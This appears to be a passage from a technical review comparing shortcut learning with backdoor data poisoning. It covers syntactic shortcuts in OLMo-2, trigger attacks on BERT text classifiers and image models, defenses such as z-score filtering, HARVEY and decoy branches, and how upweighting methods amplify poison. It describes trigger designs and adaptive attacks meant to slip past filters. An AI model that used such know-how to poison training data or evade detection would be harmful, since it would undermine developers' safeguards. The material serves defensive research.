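To test the idea under controlled conditions, the researchers took facts from a database based on Wikipedia, such as the country a place is in or the genre of a book. Each kind of fact had its own template, which was deliberately vague so that the wording gave no hint of the subject. For example, a place "is generally understood to have a fundamental association with" its country. A language model helped write the sentences, and the researchers checked and corrected them by hand. The final training set had 21,606 examples covering 17 kinds of facts.

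The researchers fine-tuned OLMo-2, a family of open language models, on this data and then changed the sentences in four ways. They replaced important words with synonyms, antonyms, or random words of the same part of speech, or paraphrased the whole sentence, which changes the grammar but keeps the meaning. They tested each version with the template from training (in-domain) and with a template from another subject area (cross-domain), for example by putting a country fact in a sentence built like the ones about genres. The table shows the share of correct answers for the instruction-tuned models, in-domain first and cross-domain second.

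| Wording | 1 billion parameters | 7 billion | 13 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0.93 → 0.42 | 0.92 → 0.51 | 0.94 → 0.40 |
| Synonyms | 0.91 → 0.40 | 0.91 → 0.43 | 0.93 → 0.42 |
| Antonyms | 0.90 → 0.41 | 0.90 → 0.49 | 0.93 → 0.56 |
| Random words | 0.24 → 0.25 | 0.22 → 0.27 | 0.13 → 0.24 |
| Paraphrase | 0.53 → 0.44 | 0.75 → 0.63 | 0.84 → 0.50 |

With the exact wording, switching to another subject's template cut accuracy by 41 to 54 percentage points. The largest model did no better than the smallest. In-domain, antonyms worked about as well as synonyms, so the meaning of the words between the two names hardly mattered. If the models had only memorized which names go together, changing the template should not have lowered accuracy so much.

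However, grammar alone was usually not enough to produce a correct answer. The fine-tuned models were right on only 13–24% of in-domain sentences with random words, though in the paper's most striking example, a model still answers "France" to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?"

The vague wording also makes it debatable whether the models learned a false rule. A sentence that says only that a person is associated with something could refer to their birthplace, their occupation or perhaps their religion. In this dataset, the template was often the best clue to which fact was wanted, so a model that used it had arguably learned the task correctly. The experiment shows that models readily learn links between grammar and subject matter, but it is weaker evidence that they rely on such links rather than the wording when the wording makes the question clear.

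Shaib and colleagues then looked for the same effect in part of FlanV2, an ordinary instruction dataset built by putting questions and answers from many existing datasets into fixed templates. Two of its tasks were judging the sentiment of tweets and deciding whether one sentence follows from another (E-SNLI), and OLMo-2-7B had trained on both. When they replaced words with synonyms, the model's accuracy on sentiment was 0.85 in-domain and 0.48 cross-domain. On E-SNLI, it was 0.61 in-domain and 0.46 cross-domain.

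Part of this gap comes from the method. The researchers didn't know exactly which templates the model had seen with which questions, so they counted a combination as in-domain if the model answered the original wording correctly and as cross-domain if it didn't. A model that fails the original wording will probably also do worse on the synonym version, whatever the reason for the failure.

The sentiment results also don't fit the paper's description of the problem well. A model that relies on grammar should still do well in-domain with antonyms or random words, but OLMo-2-7B scored only 0.46 and 0.15. The paper associates low scores on those two tests with a reliance on particular words, which would still be a shortcut, but not one based on grammar.

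On the sentiment task with synonyms, GPT-4o fell from 0.69 to 0.36, while Llama-4-Maverick stayed at 0.33. The researchers call these results speculative because they can't confirm that either model was trained on FlanV2. They also report that links between grammar and subject matter can make a model less likely to refuse harmful requests.

The controlled dataset could pass all the usual checks. The facts are right, every example has an answer, and the sentences differ because the names differ. A search for exact duplicates would not detect that thousands of them have the same grammar. Shaib and colleagues recommend testing models for links between grammar and subject area, and varying the grammar within each area. To vary the grammar, a developer has to add the missing column by labeling each example with its template.

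### The same checks on two datasets

Running the same checks on a shortcut and a dirty-label attack makes the difference between them easier to see. Suppose two datasets each have 50,000 photographs in ten classes, with no ordinary label errors. In the first, 1,000 of the 5,000 carton pictures have a seller's watermark, and no other picture does. The second has no watermarks, but an attacker has pasted a small square onto 50 pictures from other classes and changed their labels to "carton".

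| Check | Watermark shortcut | 50 poisoned images |
|---|---|---|
| Every image has a label | 100% | 100% |
| Every label is on the allowed list | 100% | 100% |
| Exact duplicates | None | None |
| Share of images labeled "carton" | 10.0% | 10.1% |
| Labels that match the picture | 100% | 99.9% |
| Review of 2,900 random labels | No errors | 95% chance of at least one error |
| Images with the mark that are labeled "carton", if someone adds a column for it | 1,000 of 1,000 | 50 of 50 |

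The first three checks give the same result for both datasets, and the balance check shows a difference too small to attract attention. An attacker who added altered copies of existing images, instead of changing the originals, might leave near-duplicates with conflicting labels, which a more thorough search for duplicates could find.

Only the two rows about correct labels separate the datasets. The watermarked cartons are cartons, so even a label review of all 50,000 images can't find anything wrong with them. The last row shows that the mark, once someone records it, predicts the label perfectly in both datasets. Researchers have searched automatically for such suspicious features to counter both shortcuts and triggers, but this is a different approach from checking data quality.

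Checking whether a dataset is representative would not necessarily reveal a shortcut either. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* distinguishes between correlations that come from how people collected the data and correlations that exist in the world. The watermark is of the first kind. Cartons in general have no watermark, so a broader selection of pictures would weaken the link. But waterbirds do spend more time on water than landbirds, so a perfectly representative collection of bird photographs would contain that correlation. Making the dataset more representative could even strengthen it.

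### From missed shortcuts to missed poisoning

Data-quality checks may catch backdoors even if they miss natural shortcuts and a planted trigger is the same kind of thing as a natural spurious feature. A label check tests whether each label matches its picture. The labels can be right in a dataset with a natural shortcut and wrong in one with a planted trigger, even when the feature predicts the label perfectly in both.

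The inference does work for clean-label poisoning. If the attacker had pasted the square onto 50 real cartons, all the labels would be correct, and the second column of results would look like the first. The reverse inference is no more reliable, because a developer whose label review catches dirty-label poisoning has no reason to think it would also catch a watermark.

Some automated label checks may miss both backdoors and natural shortcuts. A common method trains a model on part of the data and flags images in the rest where the model's prediction differs from the label. If a developer trains on four-fifths of the poisoned dataset, about 40 of the 50 poisoned images will be in the training part. The model may learn from them to associate the square with the wrong label and then predict that label for the other ten or so, so the check wouldn't flag them. A human reviewer doesn't have this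 weakness, and neither does a model that never trained on the suspect data.

### How many labels to review

A reviewer who checks only a few labels will probably miss the poisoned ones. Suppose that $k$ of $N$ images have wrong labels and the reviewer checks $n$ images chosen at random. The probability of missing all the wrong labels is approximately

$$\left(1 - \frac{n}{N}\right)^k$$

To keep this below some small number $\alpha$, the reviewer needs about

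$$n \approx N\left(1 - \alpha^{1/k}\right)$$

images. With $N = 50{,}000$, $k = 50$ and $\alpha = 0.05$, this comes to about 2,900, or 5.8% of the dataset. For a 99% chance of finding at least one, the number rises to about 4,400. A review of 100 images would find a poisoned one less than 10% of the time, and a review of 1,000 about 64% of the time.

These figures assume that the reviewer notices every wrong label. A reviewer who catches only 80% of them would need to check about 3,600 images for the same 95% chance. If the reviewer knew that the target was "carton", about 290 images from that class would be enough. Without knowing the target, the reviewer would have to check 290 images from each of the ten classes, which brings the total back to 2,900.

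Smaller attacks are much harder to find. The reviewer would need to check about 12,900 images if ten were poisoned, and about 31,600 if three were. Since a network can sometimes learn a pattern from a handful of examples, random sampling is not a dependable defense against such small attacks.

A reviewer can also find a poisoned image's wrong label without recognizing the attack. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, found that 0.54% of the labels in CIFAR-10's test set were wrong. At that rate, a sample of 2,900 would contain about 16 ordinary mistakes and three poisoned images. A reviewer who only corrected those 19 labels would leave about 47 poisoned images in the dataset. To recognize the attack, the reviewer would need at least two poisoned images in the sample and would have to notice that they have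 the same square and the same wrong label. The chance of having at least two reaches 95% at a sample of about 4,600 images.

A sample of 2,900 pictures from the dataset with the watermark would include about 58 watermarked cartons, more than enough for a person to notice the pattern. But the reviewer only has to decide whether each picture shows a carton, and all 58 do. The same review could reveal the shortcut if the reviewer also had to record what else the pictures in a class had in common.

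## Do methods made for shortcuts also catch planted triggers?

Two ideas from research on shortcuts have become defenses against backdoors, and both stop most planted triggers in published tests. One is to search the data for features that predict a label suspiciously well. The other is to let a simple model learn the easy rule, then train the main model so that it doesn't learn that rule. But these tests used only planted triggers, so they don't establish that one method can handle both backdoors and natural shortcuts.

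### Words that predict a label too well

Suppose that almost every film review with the word "mb" in it has the label "negative". The z-score measures how far such a link departs from chance:

$$z = \frac{\hat{p}(y \mid a) - p(y)}{\sqrt{p(y)\,(1 - p(y))/n}}$$

Here $n$ is the number of training examples that contain the word $a$, $\hat{p}(y \mid a)$ is the share of those examples with the label $y$, and $p(y)$ is that label's share of the whole dataset. The numerator is how much the first share exceeds the second, and the denominator is the typical size of a difference that arises by chance.

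He and colleagues borrowed their statistic, a z-score, from research on accidental shortcuts. It rests on the principle that no single word should reveal the label. Other researchers had used it to filter datasets where words such as "nobody" went with the label "contradiction". He and colleagues score every word, mark those whose z-scores lie at least 18 standard deviations from the average, and delete every training example that contains a marked word and has the suspicious label. A second filter does the same with grammatical structures. By default, they run the grammar filter first, then the word filter on the remaining examples.

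The experiments used three kinds of dirty-label attack, each with 20% of the training set poisoned. As the trigger, the attacker inserted rare words such as "mb", inserted a fixed sentence such as "I watched this movie", or rewrote the whole text in a rare grammatical form. The datasets covered film reviews (SST-2), offensive language (OLID), news topics (AG News) and question-sentence pairs (QNLI). The table gives the results for the two filters together, with BERT as the classifier.

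| Dataset and trigger | Poison missed | Clean examples removed | Attack success, no defense | Attack success, filtered data | Attack success, clean model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2, words | 0.0% | 16.7% | 100.0% | 9.0% | 9.0% |
| SST-2, sentence | 0.0% | 25.3% | 100.0% | 3.4% | 2.9% |
| SST-2, grammar | 0.5% | 26.5% | 95.9% | 29.7% | 16.9% |
| OLID, words | 0.0% | 15.5% | 99.9% | 32.8% | 32.6% |
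| OLID, sentence | 0.0% | 29.1% | 100.0% | 37.1% | 38.5% |
| OLID, grammar | 1.2% | 24.1% | 99.9% | 59.3% | 59.0% |
| AG News, words | 0.0% | 37.6% | 99.9% | 0.7% | 0.6% |
| AG News, sentence | 0.0% | 16.6% | 99.7% | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| AG News, grammar | 7.2% | 32.1% | 99.8% | 99.5% | 4.1% |
| QNLI, words | 0.0% | 22.4% | 100.0% | 5.6% | 5.4% |
| QNLI, sentence | 0.0% | 3.5% | 100.0% | 5.2% | 4.2% |
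| QNLI, grammar | 0.5% | 10.2% | 99.1% | 19.1% | 3.9% |

The last column is a rough lower limit on the attack's success rate, because even a model trained without poisoned data gives the attacker's answer on some inputs with the trigger. This happens when the model makes an ordinary mistake or when the rewriting changed the input's meaning. For inserted words and sentences, the filter brought the success rate to within 1.5 percentage points of that limit.

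The grammar trigger was harder to remove. On AG News, the filter removed 93% of the poisoned examples but left about 1,560, and the attack worked as well as before. On QNLI, it missed about 100 of 20,000 poisoned examples, but the attack still succeeded 60.3% of the time when He and colleagues trained a stronger model, RoBERTa, on the same filtered data.

The filter also deleted between 3.5% and 37.6% of the clean examples, although accuracy on ordinary test inputs barely changed. The grammar filter caused most of these deletions, because clean and poisoned sentences share many structures. When the triggers were rare words, the word filter alone caught every poisoned example and removed no more than 3.6% of the clean ones. It removed 24.6% of the clean examples in SST-2 when the trigger was the fixed sentence, probably because words like "this" and "movie" are common in film reviews.

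This shortcut method, a word filter, did better than some defenses designed for backdoors. With 5% of QNLI poisoned by the grammar trigger, a defense that clusters the model's internal representations missed all the poisoned examples, and another that compares those representations with ones from clean examples missed 75%. The word filter missed 0.7% and cut the attack success rate from 96.1% to 5.3%.

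### Why rare triggers are hard to find

The z-score depends on how often a feature occurs as well as on how well it predicts the label. With two equally common labels, $p(y)$ is 1/2. If a word always appears with the same label, $\hat{p}(y \mid a)$ is 1 and the formula reduces to

$$z = \frac{1 - \tfrac{1}{2}}{\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{4}/n}} = \sqrt{n}$$

A trigger scores 20 if it appears in 400 examples, but only about 3.2 if it appears in ten. Harmless words can reach the lower score by chance. A harmless word used ten times has a 1 in 1,024 chance of appearing with a given label every time, so among 10,000 such words, about ten would match that label perfectly.

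The filter would delete only about 100 examples because of those ten words. It would delete more because lowering the threshold to 3.2 also catches common words that are weakly linked to a label. For example, a word that appears in 1,000 reviews, 55% of them negative, also has a z-score of 3.2, so the filter would delete all 550 negative reviews that contain it.

He and colleagues' threshold of 18 standard deviations avoids this problem but misses rare triggers. If harmless words varied only by chance, their z-scores would have a standard deviation of about 1, and a perfect trigger would need $18^2 = 324$ examples to cross the threshold. Real words vary more, so it probably needs more examples than that. The lowest poisoning rate in the experiments was 1%, or about 670 sentences in SST-2. At that rate, the word filter missed 17.1% of the grammar attack's poisoned sentences, and the attack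 succeeded 38.2% of the time, about half as often as without a defense.

The problem is smaller when there are more classes. With ten equally common labels, a perfect match gives $z = 3\sqrt{n}$, so ten examples score 9.5, and a harmless word that appears in ten examples has a one in ten billion chance of having a given label every time. The white square on 600 digits would score 73. But an image dataset has no list of words to count, so someone would first have to record the square as a feature.

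A common shortcut gets a high score even if it is sometimes wrong. For example, a background that appears in 1,000 images and matches one of two equally common labels 95% of the time scores 28. The word "terrible" could easily score as high in film reviews, where it is a good reason for the label "negative". The statistic doesn't distinguish these cases because it measures how strongly a feature is linked to a label, not whether the link belongs to the task.

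He and colleagues ran their filter on unpoisoned versions of the four datasets. Accuracy changed by at most 0.7 percentage points. It rose on OLID, from 84.0% to 84.2%, and they suggest the filter may have removed spurious correlations. But repeated runs varied by up to 0.5 points, so the rise could be chance. They also measured only average accuracy, which is a poor test of whether a natural shortcut became weaker.

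They report no test against an attacker who knows about the filter. Such an attacker could use two words that activate the backdoor only together. Suppose 200 poisoned reviews contain both words and are labeled "negative", while 200 positive reviews contain only the first word and another 200 only the second. Each word then appears in 400 reviews, half of them negative, and has a z-score of 0. Counting pairs of adjacent words wouldn't help if the attacker kept the two words apart.

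### Searching for the strongest feature

Khaddaj and colleagues' detector looks for a group of training examples that strongly affect the model's output on one another, without needing a list of features. Images with the same trigger should affect one another this way if, as they assume, the trigger has the greatest feature strength. A feature's strength is how much adding one more example with that feature changes the model's output on the others that have it.

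To measure these effects, they train 100,000 models, each on a random half of the data, and record every model's output on every training example. They then fit a simple formula that predicts the output on an example $z$ by adding up one weight $w_{z,i}$ for each training example $i$ that the model saw. A large positive weight means that training on $i$ helps the model give $z$ its assigned label. For a feature $\phi$ with a support of $p$ among $n$ examples, they show that the strength is approximately

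$$s_\phi \approx \frac{1}{p}\sum_{z \in \Phi(S)} \left( \frac{1}{p}\sum_{i \in \Phi(S)} w_{z,i} \;-\; \frac{1}{n-p}\sum_{i \notin \Phi(S)} w_{z,i} \right)$$

This is the average help that examples with the feature give one another, minus the average help that they get from everything else.

The detector must then find the group with the highest value. Checking every possible group is impossible, and even a simplified version of the problem took commercial software several days. Khaddaj and colleagues therefore start from a random group and keep swapping one example for another as long as that raises the value. They repeat this 1,000 times for each of ten group sizes, from 10 to 5,120, and give high scores to examples that often appear in the final groups. They then delete the 10% of the data with the highest scores and train a new model.

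The detector was tested on CIFAR-10 with eight attacks. The table compares it with Inverse Self-Paced Learning, an earlier defense that assumes poisoned examples don't help a model classify clean ones.

| Attack | Poisoning rate | Success, no defense | Success, strength detector | Success, earlier defense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dirty-label, first setup | 1.5% | 87.9% | 0.8% | 0.7% |
| Dirty-label, first setup | 5% | 96.4% | 1.4% | 0.7% |
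| Dirty-label, second setup | 1.5% | 50.5% | 1.2% | 0.6% |
| Dirty-label, second setup | 5% | 99.2% | 2.3% | 0.8% |
| Clean-label, images also distorted | 1.5% | 15.7% | 0.9% | 0.7% |
| Clean-label, images also distorted | 5% | 58.6% | 0.8% | 0.7% |
| Clean-label, trigger only | 5% | 26.1% | 3.6% | 9.9% |
| Clean-label, trigger only | 10% | 50.6% | 3.4% | 26.1% |

The detector kept the success rate of every attack below 4%. The earlier defense did slightly better on six of the eight attacks, but it had trouble with the plain clean-label attacks, which violate its assumption.

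Accuracy on clean images fell by 1.6 to 3.3 percentage points, partly because the detector also deletes many clean images. At a poisoning rate of 1.5%, 750 of the 50,000 images are poisoned, so at least 4,250 of the 5,000 deleted images are clean.

In the second row of the table, the detector's assumption failed at first, because the trigger's measured strength was about zero in random halves of the data. Khaddaj and colleagues found that the strength estimates separated poisoned from clean images with an AUC of only 0.61, not far above guessing. When they trained on random subsets of 30% instead, the AUC rose to 0.99, which is the result the table shows. They could see that something had gone wrong because they knew which images were poisoned. A defender would have to try several subset sizes without knowing which had worked.

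Each attempt also takes a lot of computation. One small network takes about 40 seconds to train, and training 100,000 of them took roughly a day on 16 graphics processors. CIFAR-10 images are tiny, and the same procedure on a large dataset would be impractical for most developers.

The detector has no published test on natural shortcuts, and it would probably miss common backgrounds, because their feature strength is low.

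### Letting another model absorb the easy rule

Researchers who study shortcuts also have a way of weakening an easy rule without identifying the feature behind it. They train a deliberately limited model that can learn little except the easy rule, and combine it with the main model during training. In a product of experts, the two models' probabilities are multiplied:

$$p(y \mid x) \propto p_{\text{easy}}(y \mid x)\; p_{\text{main}}(y \mid x)$$

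Training adjusts the main model to raise the combined probability of the correct label. The gradient on the main model's score for that label has size $1 - p(y \mid x)$, so an example barely changes the main model when the combined probability is already close to 1.

Suppose the main model gives each of two classes a probability of 0.5. On a poisoned example, the limited model detects the trigger and gives the attacker's label a probability of 0.99. The combined probability is then 0.99 and the push is 0.01, compared with 0.5 if the main model were trained alone. On a clean example where the limited model also gives each class 0.5, the push stays at 0.5. After training, the developer discards the limited model.

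*From Shortcuts to Triggers* (2023) used a product of experts to defend against backdoors in text. According to *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling*, shallow layers absorb the trigger while the method prevents deeper layers from learning it. The later paper argues that text is the easier case because attacks on language models usually poison the data for fine-tuning a clean model. That model already represents ordinary inputs well, so the poisoned examples stand out. In an image network that starts from random parameters, poisoned and ordinary examples are mixed together at first.

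An earlier method for images, Anti-Backdoor Learning (2021), relies on models usually learning a trigger faster than the real task. Zhao and Wressnegger (2025) describe its three stages and retest it in *Two Sides of the Same Coin*. The first stage trains the model on all the data for 20 rounds, then sets aside the 1% of examples with the lowest loss. During this stage, the method pushes an example's loss back up whenever it falls below a threshold $\gamma$, which keeps the model from fitting ordinary examples too closely. The second stage continues training on the other 99%. The third trains the model to get the isolated 1% wrong, which should break the link between the trigger and the target.

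The method is sensitive to $\gamma$. If $\gamma$ is too small, the backdoor survives, and if it is too large, the model learns less from clean examples. Zhao and Wressnegger tried six values and reported the best for each attack, which a defender can't do without knowing the attack. Even with these values, the method lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 93.7% to 88.5% on average, and one attack, which slightly warps the image, still succeeded 55.8% of the time. On a reduced version of ImageNet, an attack that blends a faint pattern into the whole picture still succeeded almost every time.

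### Learning the backdoor to remove it

Zhao and Wressnegger's own method, HARVEY, trains a model to be as backdoored as possible and uses it to find the poison. Their reasoning is that a trigger is easier to learn than the real task, so a model of the poison should be more reliable than a model of the clean data. They score each training example by

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RCE}} = C\,\big(1 - p(y \mid x)\big)$$

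where $p(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the backdoored model gives to the example's label and $C$ is a constant. The score can't exceed $C$, so they split the data at $C/2$. An example is suspect if the backdoored model gives its label a probability above one half.

HARVEY first trains an ordinary model for 20 rounds and treats the half of the data with the lowest scores as suspect. It then trains a new model on the suspect half and makes it unlearn the rest, scores the whole dataset again, and selects the most suspicious examples for the next repetition. After 20 repetitions, the model has learned the trigger and little else. It also gives high probabilities to many clean images of the target class, so HARVEY uses the model from the first repetition to pick these out and return them to the clean set. HARVEY then trains a final model on only the clean set.

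The tests covered six attacks, mostly with 10% of the images poisoned. With a standard network on CIFAR-10, HARVEY cut the average attack success rate from almost 100% to 0.85%, while accuracy fell from 93.7% to 93.6%. No attack succeeded more than 2% of the time on any of the three datasets in the main comparison. The whole procedure took less than twice as long as ordinary training.

HARVEY found 99.7% of the poisoned CIFAR-10 images, but about a third of the images it removed were clean. Losing these clean images did little harm, since they were roughly 2,600 of 45,000. On datasets without poison, accuracy fell by at most 1.3 percentage points.

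Zhao and Wressnegger also tested their method, HARVEY, against an attack designed to defeat it. The attacker replaces part of the training set with copies of one clean picture of an airplane. The model learns these copies even more easily than the trigger, so the attacker hopes HARVEY will isolate them instead of the poisoned images. The backdoor succeeded at most 2.6% of the time. Accuracy fell to between 88% and 92%, partly because the copies had replaced useful images and partly because HARVEY removed more clean ones.

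### A decoy inside the network

*Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* keeps all the data and puts the trap inside the network. It adds a short side branch from the input to the final classifier, trains both paths together, and deletes the branch afterward. During training, the network's answer is a weighted average of the main path's probabilities $P_o$ and the branch's probabilities $P_h$:

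$$P(x) = w_o P_o(x) + w_h P_h(x), \qquad w_o = \frac{E(P_o)}{E(P_o) + E(P_h)}, \qquad w_h = 1 - w_o$$

$E$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty that is 0 when a path gives one class a probability of 100%. The path with the less certain prediction therefore gets more weight. With two classes, if the branch gives one of them 99% and the main path gives each 50%, $w_o$ is about 0.93.

This rule lets the main path learn ordinary images that the branch has already learned. With fixed equal weights, the branch kept what it had learned about those images, and accuracy was only 82.2% after the branch was removed. The rule would also teach the main path the trigger, so the method adds four more loss terms. These push the two paths toward different internal representations and different answers, and limit the branch to what it has already learned. On CIFAR-10, leaving out any one of the four raised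 the average attack success rate over five attacks from 0.5% to at least 30%.

With all four terms and a larger network, the average success rate of ten attacks fell from 94.5% to 0.4%, while accuracy fell from 94.5% to 93.4%. Training took about 27% longer than usual in a timing test on CIFAR-10.

A model with a low attack success rate may still misclassify images with the trigger, because the rate counts only answers that match the attacker's target. The paper gives an example of a poisoned image for which the branch predicted the target class with high confidence and the main path predicted another wrong class with equally high confidence. If a sticker on a stop sign makes a car classify it as a yield sign instead of the speed limit sign the attacker intended, the attack has still done damage. Khaddaj and colleagues directly measured accuracy on images with the trigger, and after their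 defense it was nearly as high as on clean images.

The paper tests three attacks by an attacker who knows about the decoy and adjusts the trigger using a separate network. The first makes poisoned images harder to learn, the second makes the side branch in particular learn them poorly, and the third makes their internal representations resemble those of clean images. Without the defense, these attacks succeeded between 81% and almost 100% of the time. With it, the first two succeeded at or near 0% of the time, and the third 1.9%. The adjusted triggers apparently lost these properties when the defender trained a new network from different random parameters.

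The size of the branch may be a more serious weakness. For one network, the standard two-block branch kept the success rate of an attack with a different trigger for each image to 1.1%. The same attack succeeded 86.3% of the time with one block and 65.2% with three. A branch that is too weak fails to capture a complicated trigger, while one that is too strong has such high confidence in its outputs that the weighting rule sends the poisoned images to the main path. The paper sets the size according to the main network, but a defender facing an unknown trigger can't check whether that size is right.

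### When the easy rule fits most of the data

HARVEY, the decoy branch, the z-score filter and the strength detector have published results only for planted triggers. We can therefore only infer how they would work on natural shortcuts, where it matters whether a method deletes examples or keeps them.

HARVEY can delete the examples that the easy rule explains without losing much data, because a trigger explains only a small part of the dataset. In Waterbirds, the background predicts the label for about 95% of the images. A model trained to specialize in the easiest rule would probably learn the background and mark most of those images as suspect. About 240 images would remain, all of them waterbirds on land or landbirds on water. Among these, the background again predicts the label perfectly, but in reverse, so the final model could learn that birds on land are waterbirds.

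The z-score filter would have the same effect if someone added a column for the background. It would delete the waterbirds on water and the landbirds on land, since these examples combine a background with the label it predicts.

A product of experts avoids this because it keeps every image and only reduces how much the main model learns from the easy ones. The main model also learns more from images where the easy rule gives the wrong answer, so the method suits natural shortcuts. The decoy branch method also keeps every image, but it trains the main path to give different answers from the branch. If the branch had learned the background, its answers would be right for 95% of Waterbirds images, and training the main path to differ from them could lower accuracy.

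### How far the results carry over

The evidence for planted triggers comes mostly from small images and well-known attacks. Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defenses and found that this is typical of the field. More than 73% of the defenses were tested on CIFAR-10 or an even simpler set of handwritten digits, and only about 20% were tested on the full ImageNet. About 58% of the papers considered an attacker who knows about the defense. The papers on HARVEY and the decoy method did too, but the z-score filter and the strength detector have not been tested against such an attacker.

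Abad and colleagues also ran 15 defenses themselves, in more than 3,000 experiments with five attacks, four network designs and three datasets. One was the earlier defense from Khaddaj and colleagues' comparison, which they call incompatibility clustering. It had kept the success rates of six attacks on CIFAR-10 below 1%, but on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the simple patch attack from *BadNets* still succeeded 93.8% of the time.

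Methods that isolate an easy rule had similar trouble. Anti-Backdoor Learning averaged 79.9% accuracy on clean CIFAR-100 images without poison, but 17.9% at a poisoning rate of 20%. Trap and Replace, an earlier method similar to the decoy branch, draws the backdoor into one part of the network and then replaces that part. On CIFAR-100, it reduced the attack success rate to about 7% with one network design, but only to about 51% with a vision transformer, which processes an image as a series of patches. On ImageNet, it cut accuracy on clean images to almost zero.

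Abad and colleagues acknowledge that these tests may be too harsh, because they used each defense's default settings on every dataset. But a defender who doesn't know the attack has little basis for choosing better settings. Single results can also mislead. When Abad and colleagues repeated one CIFAR-100 experiment ten times, the attack success rate varied widely for more than half of the defenses.

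Abad and colleagues did not test HARVEY, the decoy branch, the z-score filter or the strength detector, so it is uncertain how well these would hold up. The decoy method has the best evidence at scale. It reduced the success rate of a patch attack on an ImageNet vision transformer from 97.3% to 0.1% with no loss of accuracy. But that test fine-tuned a clean model, which the paper describes as the easier case. A defense that works at scale can also fail on smaller problems. Metasift was the only defense that worked well on ImageNet in Abad and colleagues' tests, where it kept accuracy between about 66% and 80%, but on CIFAR-100 it left the networks with an average accuracy of 13% or less.

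## Can a remedy for shortcuts strengthen a backdoor?

Some remedies for shortcuts give extra weight to training examples that a model gets wrong, because these often contradict the shortcut. But a model can also get poisoned examples wrong, and then the remedy strengthens the backdoor. In one experiment on CelebA, the attack success rate was 97.7% when such a method gave the poisoned examples extra weight, and 0.3% when the researchers stopped it from doing so. Conversely, some defenses against poisoning mistakenly delete minority examples.

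### Giving hard examples more weight

If every training image in Waterbirds has a background label, a developer can group the images by bird type and background, then train the network to reduce the loss on whichever group currently has the highest. Sagawa and colleagues used this method, called group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO). Labeling the backgrounds is expensive, so later methods estimate the groups instead.

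Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, start by training a network briefly and with strong weight decay, so that it learns the background rule but doesn't memorize the exceptions. The training examples it gets wrong form an error set $E$. They then train a new network on all the data, repeating each example in the error set $\lambda_{\text{up}}$ times. This amounts to minimizing

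$$\lambda_{\text{up}} \sum_{(x,y)\in E} \mathcal{L}\big(F_\Theta(x), y\big) + \sum_{(x,y)\notin E} \mathcal{L}\big(F_\Theta(x), y\big)$$

On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy rose from 72.6% to 86.7%, while average accuracy fell from 97.3% to 93.3%. The error set contained 87.5% of the waterbirds on land, although they made up only 19.1% of the set. Replacing every example in the error set with another from the same group lowered worst-group accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points. The benefit therefore comes from how much weight each group gets and hardly depends on the particular images. The method still needs a small validation set with group labels to choose its settings. When the settings were chosen for average accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy was only 62.5%.

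*No Subclass Left Behind* (Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues, 2020) introduced GEORGE, which looks for groups by training an ordinary network and clustering the images of each class according to the intermediate numbers the network computes for them. It then trains a new network with group DRO, treating each cluster as a group. Worst-group accuracy rose from 63.3% to 76.2% on Waterbirds and from 40.3% to 53.7% on CelebA.

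Neither method checks whether labels are correct, so a landbird mislabeled "waterbird" can end up in the error set for the same reason as a real waterbird on land.

### Forty-eight mislabeled birds

In *Like Oil and Water*, Panaitescu-Liess, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when the training data are poisoned. For Waterbirds, they pasted a white square near the bottom right corner of pictures of landbirds on land and labeled the pictures "waterbird". These about 48 images made up 1% of the training set and had the same label and background as the smallest minority group, the 56 real waterbirds on land. For CelebA, the researchers did the same with pictures of dark-haired men, which they labeled as blond.

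To measure the effect of the extra weight, they also ran each method with the poisoned examples removed from its upweighted set but kept in the training data at their normal weight.

| | Just Train Twice, Waterbirds | Just Train Twice, CelebA | GEORGE, Waterbirds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned examples selected | 98.5% | 99.9% | 98.5% |
| Smallest minority group selected | 94.6% | 96.7% | 93.4% |
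| Large groups selected | 5.0% | 9.8% | 12.5% |
| Attack success, poison not upweighted | 0.5% | 0.3% | 0.4% |
| Attack success, method as designed | 20.4% | 97.7% | 15.8% |

Both methods selected poisoned examples slightly more often than real minority examples. Worst-group accuracy was still between 77% and 79% in all three cases, so a developer who checked only that score would think the remedy had worked.

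The attack was stronger on a larger network, where it succeeded 70.6% of the time on Waterbirds. Its success also depended on which pictures the attacker mislabeled. On CelebA, the attack succeeded more than 90% of the time with pictures from any of the three large groups, but only 0.1% of the time with pictures of blond men. Networks tend to classify blond men as dark-haired, so the wrong label probably agreed with the first network's answer and kept the pictures out of the error set.

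The evidence for clean-label attacks is weaker. Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues tried one that very slightly alters images of waterbirds on land to make the network misclassify five particular test images. Just Train Twice selected all the altered images, but attack success rose only from 13.3% to 20.0%, a difference of one image over three runs with five targets each.

### How 1% becomes 11%

The selection rates show how much the poison gains. In the Waterbirds experiment, $\lambda_{\text{up}}$ was 100, so each selected image appeared 100 times and every other image once. If a group makes up a share $a_g$ of the training set and the method selects a fraction $q_g$ of it, its new share is

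$$\frac{a_g\,(1 + 99\,q_g)}{\sum_h a_h\,(1 + 99\,q_h)}$$

| Group | Original share | Fraction selected | Average copies per image | New share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds on their usual background | 94.0% | 5.0% | 6.0 | 61.2% |
| Landbirds on water | 3.8% | 36.9% | 37.5 | 15.6% |
| Waterbirds on land | 1.2% | 94.6% | 94.7 | 12.4% |
| Poisoned images | 1.0% | 98.5% | 98.5 | 10.8% |

The method gives waterbirds on land the weight they need, but it increases the poison's share by nearly the same factor.

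The larger share matters because these networks train with strong weight decay, which suppresses rare rules. In the earlier calculation with one weight, the trigger's effect on the output can be written in terms of the poisoned share $p$:

$$ws = \frac{p s^2 r}{p s^2 + \lambda}$$

With $s = 1$, $r = 2$ and an invented penalty of $\lambda = 0.05$, raising the share from 1% to 10.8% increases the effect from 0.33 to 1.37, which is above the threshold of 1 where the answer flips.

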